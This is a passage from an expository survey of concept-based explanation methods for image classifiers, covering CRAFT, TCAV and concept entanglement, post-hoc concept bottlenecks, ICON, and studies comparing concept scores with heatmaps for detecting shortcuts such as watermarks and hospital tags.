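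CFM names concepts more quickly by using CLIP, which represents pictures and words in the same space. Wittenmayer and colleagues give each concept the word whose CLIP representation is closest to the concept's direction. For specific concepts, they first add the directions of the parent concepts, because later entries in their dictionary contain only the detail that the broader ones lack. When they asked people to describe concepts in one or two words, the descriptions were closer to the assigned names than to names drawn at random from the same dictionary. This is a weak test, and they concede that the naming still needs work. The auditor couldn't use this method directly on an ordinary horse classifier, because it has no text representation to compare with.

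### The list comes back

Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, move the names to the start of the factorisation. A language model lists 25 visual concepts for each class, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. CLIP then estimates how well each concept matches each region of each photograph, and the program puts these estimates in a table $S$. In CRAFT, the program learns both tables. Here $S$ stays fixed, and the program learns only the directions:

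$$\min_{W \ge 0} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\| \bar{A} - S W^\top \|_F^2$$

where $\bar{A}$ contains the classifier's activations at every position. Each direction therefore has a name from the beginning. Concepts that don't help to rebuild the activations get small weights, so the classifier has some say in which names survive.

On 500 ImageNet classes, the researchers measured how much adding the most important concepts restored the classifier's performance, and how much removing them lowered it. Higher scores are better on both measures.

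| Method | Adding concepts | Removing concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Names fixed first | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 |

Like CRAFT, FACE and ICE are factorisation methods that don't name their concepts. The method with named concepts did about as well as the best of these, and on photographs of the retina it did better at removal, scoring 0.954 against 0.863 for FACE. When Akash and colleagues let the program learn $S$ as well, the removal score on ImageNet dropped from 0.902 to 0.507. They take this as evidence that the words steer the method towards directions that matter to the classifier. But the comparison changes both the words and whether $S$ is fixed. A better control would keep $S$ fixed but use 25 concepts for an unrelated class.

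This method gives up the main advantage of looking in the model first. The language model would probably leave "watermark" off its list for horses. The factorisation must still assign the watermark's activations somewhere, probably to whichever named concept CLIP matches with that part of the picture, perhaps "grassy field". The auditor would then see a plausible name on a direction that partly represents lettering. The removal score could still be high, because the direction does affect the classifier's output.

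She can avoid this by computing the importance scores before naming the concepts, since neither a Sobol index nor a contribution to the class score requires a name. In the small factorisation above, the second concept has an index of 9/10 before anyone has called it lettering. If no word seems to fit an important concept, she then has reason to look at more of its crops, including the weaker ones, rather than drop it from the report.

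## Whether a concept score shows what the model uses

A layer's activations can contain enough information to distinguish watermarked photographs from clean ones even if the classifier doesn't use watermarks to predict "horse". An auditor who gets a high concept score for "watermark" therefore needs to know whether the classifier uses watermarks or the layer merely encodes them. Researchers disagree about whether a concept activation vector (CAV) can be used to distinguish these cases.

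Defenders point out that a TCAV score depends on the gradient of the class score, so the classifier should have zero sensitivity to a direction it ignores. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026), a study of programs that grade language learners' speech, likewise presents CAVs as a way to separate attributes that a model merely represents, such as a speaker's gender, from those that affect the grade.

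Critics reply that a CAV also depends on which things appear together in the probe dataset, the labelled pictures that define the concept. Both claims are consistent with the formula, which multiplies a gradient from the classifier by a vector from the pictures. A correct gradient can't make up for a vector that points the wrong way.

### Two concepts that always appear together

A concept is decodable from a layer if a simple classifier, usually a linear one called a linear probe, can predict it from the layer's activations. The concept drives the output if changing only that concept in the picture changes the class score. A concept can be decodable without driving the output. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which erasing a decodable property from a model's activations often left the predictions unchanged.

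Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is 1 if the picture shows a triangle and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 if the object is red and 0 otherwise. The score for the class "triangle" equals the first activation, so its gradient is (1, 0). Red can be decoded perfectly from the layer, but the classifier doesn't use it for this score.

If the auditor collects red objects of every shape, and objects of every shape in other colours, the CAV for red is (0, 1) and the sensitivity is 0, as the defenders expect. But if all her red objects are triangles and none of her other objects are, the pictures of red objects lie at (1, 1) and the rest at (0, 0). The CAV is then (0.71, 0.71), the sensitivity is 0.71 for every image, and the TCAV score is 1. She would get the same CAV for "triangle", and no calculation on these pictures could separate the two concepts.

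Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, call this entanglement and tested it with Elements, an artificial dataset of coloured, textured shapes. They trained networks on three versions:

- In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely.
- In the second, only triangles could be red.
- In the third, red and triangles never appeared without each other.

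The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive association in the first version and a small one in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar to each other as repeated CAVs for the same concept.

They then computed TCAV scores for "striped triangle", a class that doesn't depend on colour. In the first version, only stripes and triangles had high scores across several layers. In the second, red did too. The network had correctly classified all 2,374 test images with a striped triangle, so Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that it used red. This doesn't rule it out, though, because red always came with a triangle in the training data. A network could raise its score for the class slightly when an image contains red and still classify every triangle correctly. Testing the network on a striped red square would show more directly whether it uses red.

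Real photographs can have the same problem. Rane and colleagues describe a study of celebrity portraits in which beards and neckties appeared almost only on men. The CAVs for beards and neckties pointed in nearly the same direction, and adding "necktie" to a generated face also added facial hair.

### One concept at several layers

Auditors also have to choose a layer, and the choice can change the answer. Nicolson and colleagues call two CAVs consistent if moving along the first has the same effect on the later layer as moving along the second. If $f$ is the part of the network between the two layers, this requires

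$$f(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2$$

for the activations $a$ of every image. They prove that this is possible only if $f$ is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats itself at intervals of exactly $v_1$. It is hard to see why a trained network would have this form, so CAVs for "striped" at two layers probably capture different aspects of stripes.

In one Elements network, a linear probe recognised shapes with over 93% accuracy at every layer tested. Yet the TCAV score for "cross" indicated a positive influence on one class at one layer and a negative one at the next. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, stripes appeared to matter for tigers and leopards at the penultimate layer but not at earlier ones.

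To measure how common such disagreement is, Nicolson and colleagues computed $|2p - 1|$ for each pair of concept and class, where $p$ is the share of layers with a TCAV score above the level for random CAVs. The result is 1 if all layers agree and 0.5 if three out of four do. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a selection of ImageNet classes. But for 14% of the ImageNet pairs, the result was 0.5 or lower, so at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. An auditor who tests only one layer will usually get the majority answer, but she can't tell from that layer alone whether she has.

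A CAV's dependence on position can mislead an auditor too, but it can also be useful. For the class "striped triangles on the left", CAVs for stripes on the left had high scores, while CAVs for stripes on the right often did no better than random ones. An auditor could make a separate CAV for a watermark in each corner to test whether the classifier treats the corners differently.

### Changing the example pictures

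The most direct test of the critics' claim is to keep the same classifier and change the probe dataset. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used two probe datasets, ADE20K (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images), to explain one network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene.

A simple method that predicts the network's output from the concepts labelled in each image gave different explanations with different datasets. For "hockey arena", the most important concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20K, but plaything and road with Pascal. Network Dissection also gave very different names to 60 of 123 units when the dataset changed. One unit was named "pool table" with ADE20K and "horse" with Pascal.

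For 32 concepts, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained one CAV on ADE20K and another on Pascal. The average cosine similarity between the two was below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Both sets classified their concepts accurately, so two CAVs for the same concept can be accurate and still point in different directions. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the datasets are responsible. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20K images. They compared vectors rather than TCAV scores, which may differ less, because two quite different vectors can still give the same sign when multiplied by a gradient.

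The second experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues raises doubts about whether a network could plausibly use the concepts to recognise classes. If a network recognises a bedroom by first recognising a bed, beds should be easier to learn than bedrooms. They trained linear classifiers to recognise the Broden concepts from another network's activations, and measured how well each classifier ranked images with the concept above those without it. The median score, normalised for how common each concept is, was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. For bird photographs, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom".

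The gap between the scene and concept scores is large, but the comparison favours the scenes. The scene scores came from a network trained to recognise scenes, while the concept scores came from only a linear classifier on top of an already trained network. A bathroom classifier could also combine several unreliable signs of toilets and bathtubs into one reliable decision. A low concept score is a good reason to doubt an explanation, but it doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the concept.

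The choice of pictures without the concept also affects a CAV. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to detect melanoma and tested medical concepts such as "irregular streaks". CAVs that used random skin photographs as negative examples were only 50–65% accurate. Using photographs that doctors had labelled as lacking the feature raised accuracy to 60–75%. But the CAVs for "regular" and "irregular" versions of a feature were then often more similar to each other than to the CAV for any other concept, presumably because both had the same negative examples. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of CAVs could give meaningful TCAV scores, even though the scores looked medically sensible, with high scores for irregular features in malignant lesions.

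Someone could also deliberately manipulate a concept score by altering the example images. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (Brown and Kvinge, 2022) shows that subtle changes to these images can make an irrelevant concept appear important or an important one appear irrelevant, so an auditor should know where her examples came from.

### Random numbers with concept names

Another way to argue that a model uses concepts is to build them into it. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model converts a trained network's activations into concept scores and uses a newly trained final layer to predict the class from those scores alone. If the model is accurate, one might conclude that the concepts contain the information the task requires.

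Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the concept scores with random weighted sums of the activations. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose with the number of random sums. Models using real concepts were only marginally more accurate than models of the same size using random sums.

The reason is that the final layer can undo the mixing. Suppose a layer has two activations, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the random sums are $2a_1 + a_2$ and $a_1 - a_2$. Adding the sums and dividing by three gives $a_1$, and subtracting the second sum from $a_1$ gives $a_2$. Someone could name the first sum "beak" and the second "wing" without affecting the accuracy. Real layers have hundreds of activations, but these tend to vary in far fewer independent ways, so a moderate number of random sums can be enough.

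Schmalwasser and colleagues then used Elements, where the true concepts are known, to check the concept scores themselves. They compared the trained final layer with a fixed rule that assigns the correct class if the concepts are right:

| How the model learned its concepts | Concepts right | Classes right, trained layer | Classes right, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
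| Task images, a quarter of labels randomly wrong | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Abstract patterns, true labels | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained layer was nearly perfect every time, even when the fixed rule did little better than the 2.8% accuracy expected from guessing. Random labelling errors did little harm because they cancelled out, but systematic errors, such as labelling every patch of water "boat", did not cancel out. The 85% for Grounding DINO is probably misleading, since a model can get most concepts right by calling them absent when each picture contains only a few.

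These results show that accuracy is poor evidence for what a concept means, but they don't show that every CAV score is wrong. The study also provides a practical check that needs no concept labels for the task images. If a simple classifier can easily distinguish the activations of the concept pictures from those of the task images, the concepts probably won't transfer well. In the Elements tests, this measure correlated with the actual errors at above 0.9.

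Accurate concept predictions don't show which concepts the output depends on. In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026), a bottleneck model predicted its concepts with 97.7% accuracy, yet 58.4% of their effect on the output came through concepts labelled absent. Using a concept's absence may sometimes be reasonable, but an explanation that lists only the concepts present would omit more than half of the effect.

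### ICON

Rane and colleagues trace the false alarms to testing each concept on its own. Their method, Independent Canonical Concepts (ICON), analyses all the concepts together. The auditor provides a few hundred images with labels for every concept and for the outcome that the model predicts. ICON then divides up the variance of a layer's activations, which is how much they differ from image to image:

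1. Find the weighted sum of the concepts and the weighted sum of the activations that vary together most strongly. This technique is partial least squares. The outcome counts as one of the concepts.
2. Subtract what the pair accounts for and look for the next one. Stop when a new pair would explain less than 1% of the total association.
3. For each pair, add the original concepts to a regression one at a time, starting with the one that has the largest weight. Credit each concept with the additional variance that it explains.

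The shares and the unexplained remainder $U$ add up to one:

$$\sum_k I_k + U = 1$$

where $I_k$ is the share of concept $k$, added up over all pairs. A linear probe or CAV provides no equivalent of $U$, which warns the auditor that her list doesn't account for everything in the layer.

The third step determines how ICON credits correlated concepts. Suppose watermarks and meadows have a correlation of 0.6 in the horse photographs, and a layer with a single activation responds only to watermarks, with a correlation of 0.8. By itself, "watermark" explains $0.8^2 = 64\%$ of the variance. "Meadow" by itself explains $(0.6 \times 0.8)^2 = 23\%$, but only because meadows accompany watermarks. ICON adds "watermark" first and credits it with 64%. "Meadow" then explains no further variance, so it gets 0%, and the remaining 36% is unexplained.

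This rule can also make a concept that matters look unimportant. Suppose the activation responds to both watermarks and meadows, with weights of 0.5 and 0.4, plus noise that brings its variance to 1. ICON would credit watermarks with 55% and meadows with only 10%, because the rule assigns everything the two share to the first concept. Rane and colleagues say that this is a convention, which they chose to reduce false alarms. The data can't determine which concept should get the shared part, and if two concepts always appear together, everything they explain is shared.

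### A simulation with known answers

To test ICON, Rane and colleagues generated small artificial images from a known set of causes. Of 100 concepts, 15 affected the images. The other 85 did not, but many of them were correlated with one of the 15. A concept's true importance was the share of a layer's variance that changing the concept would produce. They trained 90 networks and gave every method the same 500 images and 30 concepts per network. An error of 0 means that a method recovered the true shares exactly, and 1 means complete disagreement.

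| Layer | ICON | Best of seven alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Second hidden layer from the output | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Last hidden layer | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 |

As the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes assigned to the irrelevant ones grew 8- to 12-fold. The importance that ICON assigned to them hardly changed.

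The comparison somewhat favours ICON, because the true answer is a share of variance, which ICON estimates. Probe and CAV scores are on other scales, as Rane and colleagues acknowledge. A more important problem is that a concept can account for variance in a hidden layer without the network using it. In the first layer in the table, 72–84% of the true importance belonged to image features unrelated to the outcome, and by the output this had fallen to 1–2%. ICON's share at a hidden layer therefore mostly describes what the network encodes. To find out whether the network uses a concept, an auditor has to follow it to the output, where an older statistical method did slightly better than ICON.

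### The artefact that the model had never seen

In the second test, Rane and colleagues removed every skin photograph that showed the edge of a microscope lens and trained a network on the rest to diagnose lesions. They inserted artificial lens edges into some melanoma photographs in the auditing data, which raised the correlation between lens edges and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. The network hadn't seen a lens edge in training, so it couldn't have learned to use one as a shortcut.

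ICON gave the lens edge less than 1% in the last two layers every time. The score from linear probes rose with the correlation, up to 12% of the total for all concepts and diagnoses. Two kinds of CAV also gave the lens edge high scores, which fluctuated as the correlation changed. In a similar test with an artificial timestamp, one kind of CAV gave the timestamp about 9% and the other gave it between 0.5% and 11%, although no network had seen a timestamp in training.

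This is strong evidence against treating such scores as signs of a learned shortcut, but the CAVs can be partly defended. A network can react to something absent from its training data, as classifiers do when someone blacks out part of a picture, and a gradient would reflect that reaction. The TCAV scores in the comparison also ignore the size of the reaction, and Rane and colleagues did not test integrated conceptual sensitivity, which accounts for it. At a correlation of 0.94, ICON's score is low partly by design, since "melanoma" would absorb most of what it shares with the lens edge, so the result at 0.30 is more convincing.

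A method that never flagged anything would also pass this test, so Rane and colleagues trained nine more networks with lens edges in 10% to 90% of the melanoma photographs. They audited all ten networks on the same images. The lens edge's share at the output rose from about 0% for the clean network to 43% for the one trained on the most lens edges. The accuracy that depended on the lens edge rose to 7 percentage points.

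The 43% is a share of only the variance that the supplied concepts and diagnoses explain. At the output, 55% of the variance was unexplained for the clean network and 42% for the network trained with 40% lens edges. If the network with the 43% figure also left 42% unexplained, the lens edge would account for about a quarter of its total variance.

In two brain-scan applications, nobody knew beforehand which concepts the networks used, so Rane and colleagues checked ICON's results in other ways. For a network that detected binge drinking with 60% accuracy, ICON pointed to sex as a shortcut. After they retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53%, close to chance. For a network that predicted age, linear probes ranked employment status and sex highest after age itself, while ICON gave no concept other than age more than 1%. A separate statistical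 test, which accounted for age and the other concepts, found that the predictions depended on only three of eight suspected concepts, the same three that ICON had ranked highest.

ICON assumes that concepts relate linearly to the activations, so it could miss a concept whose examples form several separate clusters, such as stripes on tigers and on zebras. The unexplained share would include both that concept and any concept missing from the list, and ICON cannot distinguish the two or identify what is missing. Because it works from observed correlations, Rane and colleagues recommend confirming its results with targeted tests.

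### What can be done about misleading CAVs

The standard safeguard is to compare a CAV with CAVs trained on random pictures. This detects unstable scores, but it can't detect entanglement, because a CAV that mixes red with triangles still differs from a random one. The irrelevant colour in the bar experiment of Schrouff and colleagues also passed this check.

A better control is to test for something the model can't have learned, as Rane and colleagues did with the timestamp. An auditor could add an unusual mark to her own pictures, make it as common in one class as the suspected shortcut is, and compute its score. If the mark scores nearly as high as "watermark", the "watermark" score is weak evidence that the model uses watermarks.

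She can also choose her negative examples more carefully. Delzer and Bender advise taking all the pictures for a CAV from the same class, for example horses with and without watermarks, so that the CAV doesn't also point towards horses. This can't help if every horse photograph has a watermark.

The pattern-based CAV from *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) addresses a different fault. A linear classifier finds the direction that best separates two sets of pictures, which may not be the direction in which the concept changes the activations. Suppose that adding a watermark moves the activations by (1, 0), and that unrelated differences between pictures make both activations vary equally, with a correlation of 0.8. The best separating direction is then (0.78, −0.62), because subtracting the second activation cancels some of the unrelated variation. If the gradient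 of the class score is (0.5, 1), adding a watermark raises the score, but the sensitivity along this CAV is −0.23.

The pattern-based CAV avoids this by using a difference of averages, as Visual-TCAV does. In this example, the difference is (1, 0). Pahde and colleagues tested the pattern-based CAV on skin photographs, hand X-rays and artificial birds. They made pairs of images that differed only in the concept, and used the change in activations within each pair as the true direction. Pattern-based CAVs were closer to the true direction at every layer tested, although they separated the two sets of pictures less well.

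But averages don't remove entanglement. If red always comes with triangles, the difference between the averages contains both. Delzer and Bender give the same warning, and one of the two CAVs that failed on the lens edge and the timestamp was pattern-based. (Pahde is also one of the researchers behind ICON, so this isn't a rival's verdict.)

The image pairs are probably the best remedy where an auditor can make them, because only the concept differs between the two images. Pahde and colleagues used them to judge CAVs rather than to replace the example pictures, so their value in an ordinary audit is less well tested. The pairs also require clean edits, and a timestamp is easier to edit cleanly than a beard.

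### The same confusion inside an outline

Segment methods can also confuse concepts, because a segment's name is applied to everything inside its outline. A mask named "triangle" on a red, striped triangle also contains red and stripes. Averaging a heatmap over the mask gives one number for all three, and erasing the segment removes all three at once. CAVs built from masks, like those of Elisha and colleagues, leave out the rest of the picture, but a CAV for "yellow beak" still mixes the colour with the shape.

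Segments and concept activation vectors (CAVs) fail on different pairs of concepts. Beards and neckties may always appear together, but they occupy different pixels, so an auditor can erase the necktie and leave the beard. A CAV built from pictures of men in ties wouldn't separate the two. Colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so outlining a segment can't separate them, but a CAV can if the auditor's examples include red squares and blue triangles.

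Neither method can separate a watermark's lettering from its pale colour if every watermark in the data is pale, because the two always appear together and cover the same area. To find out which one the classifier responds to, a researcher would have to make new pictures, with the same lettering in a dark colour or a pale patch without letters, and compare the horse scores.

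## Whether concepts find more faults than heatmaps

An auditor has limited time, so she will judge a method mainly by whether it exposes faults she would otherwise have missed. Supporters of concepts claim an advantage because a concept score comes with a name and a number, while someone has to interpret a heatmap. The evidence for this advantage is fairly good when the auditor already suspects the model's shortcut, but heatmaps and fixed lists of concepts both do badly when she doesn't.

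### Captions on photographs of taxis

The best-known comparison is based on captioned photographs that Kim and colleagues used to check TCAV. They wrote a caption at the bottom of photographs of zebras, taxis and cucumbers. The caption always named the right class in one training set, while random words such as "rabbit" replaced some or all of the captions in the others. They tested each network on photographs without captions, where a network that relies on the picture should still do well. By this measure, every network relied more on the picture than on the caption for taxis, even the one trained with captions that were always correct. For cucumbers, which of the two mattered more varied between networks. The TCAV scores matched these results.

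Fifty online workers took part in a test of whether heatmaps convey the same information. Each worker judged one network, trained on captions that were either all correct or all random. Each completed six tasks, one for each combination of three classes and two heatmap methods. In each task, the worker looked at four photographs with their heatmaps, then rated the importance of the picture and of the caption on ten-point scales.

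Workers using the heatmaps chose the right answer 52% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. If the 300 judgements are independent, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so there is no sign that the heatmaps helped. The workers were also about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one heatmap method led them to the right answer, the other did not.

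This is a poor result for judging heatmaps by eye, but it doesn't directly compare heatmaps with concepts. A formula produced the TCAV scores, and Kim and colleagues don't report showing those scores to any workers. A program could have scored the heatmaps too, by averaging them over a mask named "caption". TCAV also did less well in the tag experiment of De Santis and colleagues, which used the same three classes.

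### Dogs pasted into bamboo forests

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) came closer to a fair comparison by averaging each heatmap over the pixels of a known object, much as Segment Attribution Tables do. Yang and Kim pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, at random places in photographs of ten kinds of scene to make 100,000 pictures. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Without the pasted objects, the object network could only guess, while the scene network's accuracy rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%. A good method should therefore give the objects much more importance in the object network than in the scene network.

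They scored each method by the difference

$$G(f_{\text{object}}) - G(f_{\text{scene}})$$

where $G$ is the average attribution of the object's pixels over correctly classified pictures. (A method that always returned a blank heatmap would seem good at ignoring irrelevant objects, but its difference would be zero.) For TCAV, $G$ is the TCAV score of the object. TCAV had the largest difference, and Grad-CAM came immediately behind it. The order of these two means little, though, because a TCAV score is a share of images and the average for Grad-CAM is a brightness.

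Another of their tests avoids the problem of scale. They trained ten scene networks and varied how many of the ten scene classes contained dogs. Bamboo forests always had a dog, so a dog was strong evidence of a bamboo forest when no other class had one, and useless when every class did. Removing the dogs lowered accuracy on bamboo forests by 19 percentage points for the network trained with dogs in one class, and by 2 points for the one with dogs in all ten. Across the ten networks, TCAV's results had the highest correlation with this drop, again closely followed by Grad-CAM's. The results of the other heatmap methods changed much less from one network to the next.

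However, the drops fell into two groups. They were between 14 and 21 points for the networks with dogs in up to six classes, and within 2 points of zero for the rest. A method could get a high correlation just by telling these two groups apart.

Yang and Kim also ran two tests on individual pictures, which TCAV could not enter because it gives only one score per class:

- They compared the attribution of a pasted object with that of the piece of scene it covered. Removing the object usually made the scene network more confident, so the object should have the lower value. Grad-CAM and plain gradients got this right most often.
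- They computed a dog-shaped pattern that left the network's scores almost unchanged when they added it to a picture. Every heatmap method except Grad-CAM and plain gradients gave the pattern much more attribution than the original pixels in over 80% of pictures.

In this benchmark, the choice of heatmap method mattered more than the choice between heatmaps and concepts. But the testers knew the object was a dog and where it was, and they used 100 pictures with dogs to train the CAV. An auditor has these advantages only for shortcuts she already suspects.

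### A hospital tag that nobody mentioned

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens without that advantage. Their networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis in knee X-rays, or recognised dog breeds. In the training pictures of one class, the researchers added a hospital tag or vertical stripes, or blurred the background.

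To check that the networks had learned these shortcuts, they added the tag, stripes or blur to pictures that a network assigned to other classes. They called the network faulty if more than 85% of the predictions switched to the class with the shortcut, and sound if fewer than 10% switched for every shortcut and class.

They compared heatmaps with a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical pictures. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. For plain gradients on the hand X-rays, the averages were:

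| What they compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty network's heatmaps of pictures with the shortcut, and a map of the shortcut alone | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Faulty and sound networks' heatmaps of pictures with the shortcut | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Faulty and sound networks' heatmaps of clean pictures | 0.37 | 0.28 |

The heatmaps located the tag fairly well when it was in the picture, but they did not locate the blur. They also highlighted the tag in the sound network, where their similarity to a map of the tag alone was 0.56, close to the 0.65 for the faulty network. An auditor who saw a bright patch over the tag could easily have mistaken a sound network for a faulty one. Guided backpropagation located the tag best, at 0.81, but also produced more false alarms than the other methods on the hand X-rays.

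The last row represents an auditor who has only clean pictures. On the researchers' scale, 0.37 is weak similarity, so the faulty network's heatmaps differed from the sound network's. But the auditor has no sound network to compare with, and two networks can differ for reasons unrelated to tags. A heatmap of an untagged hand also has no tag to highlight.

TCAV did better when the researchers included the tag or the stripes among the concepts. Its scores then revealed the faulty networks and raised no false alarms about the sound ones. (The CAVs that Rane and colleagues tested did raise false alarms when the artefact was correlated with a diagnosis in the auditing data.) TCAV struggled to detect the blur even when the researchers tested for it. When they used only clinical concepts, such as finger joints and the wrist, a statistical test could not distinguish the scores of faulty networks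 from those of sound ones. Kim is an author of this study too, which makes its criticism of TCAV more credible.

The researchers also tested training-point ranking, which estimates how much each training picture affected the network's error on a test picture. When the test picture had a tag, more of the top-ranked pictures had one too if the network was faulty. This helps only if the auditor picks a tagged test picture and notices what the top pictures have in common. A common quality measure for these rankings is the share of top pictures from the same class as the test picture. It even improved for faulty networks, because all the tagged training pictures belonged to one class.

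### Two hundred people decide whether to deploy

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts and told the other group nothing. The heatmaps came from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of a picture. The median ratings were:

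| Explanation | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the faulty classifier. This is the best evidence that concepts help people act on a fault, but it applies only to a visible shortcut they had been warned about.

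The explanations were of some use to people who had no warning. With heatmaps or TCAV, their median rating was 4 for the sound classifier and 3 for the faulty one, while those with neither a warning nor an explanation gave both a 4. But a rating of 3 would not stop a deployment. Medians on a five-point scale are also crude, and people who had a warning but no explanation rated the faulty classifier above the sound one.

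"Unknown" covers two situations. In the comparisons of heatmaps, it means that the auditor has no pictures with the tag. In many audits she would have some without knowing that they mattered, as with the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC. She might then notice the watermark, particularly if she sorts the heatmaps into groups. If she has no such pictures, her task is much harder, and a method that depends on her test pictures probably couldn't show her the tag.

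### Why a fixed vocabulary fails

Concept scores for a fixed list can't warn of a missing concept because TCAV tests each concept separately. Suppose a layer has one activation for the wrist, $a_1$, and one for the hospital tag, $a_2$. A sound network and a faulty one compute the score for a class as

$$h_{\text{sound}} = a_1 \qquad\qquad h_{\text{faulty}} = a_1 + 5a_2$$

The CAV for "wrist" is (1, 0). The sensitivity along it and the TCAV score are both 1 in each network. The CAV for "tag" is (0, 1), and the sensitivity along it is 0 in the sound network and 5 in the faulty one. The tag has five times the wrist's weight in the faulty network, but an auditor who tests only the wrist gets the same result from both networks and wouldn't find the fault by testing more parts of the hand.

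Segment tables have the same weakness, because a table without a row for tags can't rank them. Hinns and Martens included "watermark" in the list of prompts for their watermark test, so the test doesn't show whether an auditor would have thought of watermarks.

One reply to this criticism is to have a model write the list from the pictures, as OCCAM does. This would probably work for many visible marks, but not for the blur, which has no outline. Erasing a segment named "background" would remove the blur along with everything else behind the dog, so a drop in the score wouldn't show that the blur was the cause.

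Another reply is to extract concepts from the network before naming them. Adebayo and colleagues consider this promising, but when they tried segmentation algorithms of the kind that ACE uses, the algorithms isolated the tag in only 25% of the pictures and were ineffective for the stripes and the blur. This tested only the segmentation step of concept discovery. CRAFT's rectangular crops don't depend on outlines, and newer segmentation models might isolate the tag more often. Somebody must still recognise the resulting pattern as a fault.

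A method can also report how much its concepts leave unexplained, as ICON does. In the example above, if the two activations vary independently and equally, the wrist accounts for 1/26, or about 4%, of the variance in the faulty network's score. The auditor would see from the other 96% that her list is badly incomplete. In practice the signal is much weaker, since ICON left more than half of the output's variance unexplained even for a network that had not learned the planted shortcut.

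*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) challenges the conclusion of Adebayo and colleagues more directly. According to its full title, some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts, and it proposes a measure comparable across all types of explanation. Such a measure would be useful because visual similarity works only for heatmaps. But explanations of faulty and sound networks can differ in ways that only a program detects. An auditor who has no sound network for comparison needs signs of a fault that she can see and interpret in the explanations themselves.

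Lapuschkin and colleagues found the strip of repeated pixels in the aeroplane photographs by sorting heatmaps with SpRAy. This is probably still the clearest discovery of an unsuspected fault. It shows that an explanation can expose something new without named concepts, though one success doesn't make SpRAy reliable.

### Finding a shortcut and removing it

An April 2026 study by Delzer and Bender contains a less obvious example of the same kind. They judged SpRAy by whether it could label a shortcut they had chosen, and it often failed. In one set of tissue images, they wanted it to separate two hospitals by the colour of the pictures, but it grouped pictures partly covered by a black bar that occurred in only one class. For photographs of blond and dark-haired people, they chose gender as the shortcut, and SpRAy often grouped the pictures by background colour.

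For Delzer and Bender's purpose, these were errors. An auditor would want to know about both the bars and the backgrounds, since a black bar that occurs in only one class is a plausible shortcut. Delzer and Bender had no labels for either, so they did not measure how much the networks relied on them. The auditor would have to check that by editing the pictures.

SpRAy also required a lot of manual work in the study. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so the researchers drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots. Even then, label accuracy for the rarest combinations of class and shortcut was sometimes as low as 20%. Cluster quality seemed to depend on whether the heatmaps were consistent within a group and different between groups, and the clearest heatmaps did not always give the best clusters.

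Most of the study compares ways of repairing a classifier. Two of them use a CAV for the shortcut, so they need labelled examples of it. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) needs no such labels and works in these steps:

1. An image generator makes small, realistic changes to each picture until the classifier changes its label.
2. A judge looks at each edited picture and decides whether the true class has changed.
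3. If it hasn't, the edited picture goes into the training data with its original label.
4. The classifier's last layer trains on the enlarged set.

In one example, a classifier that detects smiles changed its prediction to "smiling" after the generator made a watermark bolder and left the mouth unchanged. A person comparing the two pictures can recognise the fault without a list of concepts or a heatmap. This may be the most useful technique in the study for someone who doesn't know what to look for, but the generator has to be able to draw the feature that the classifier uses as a shortcut.

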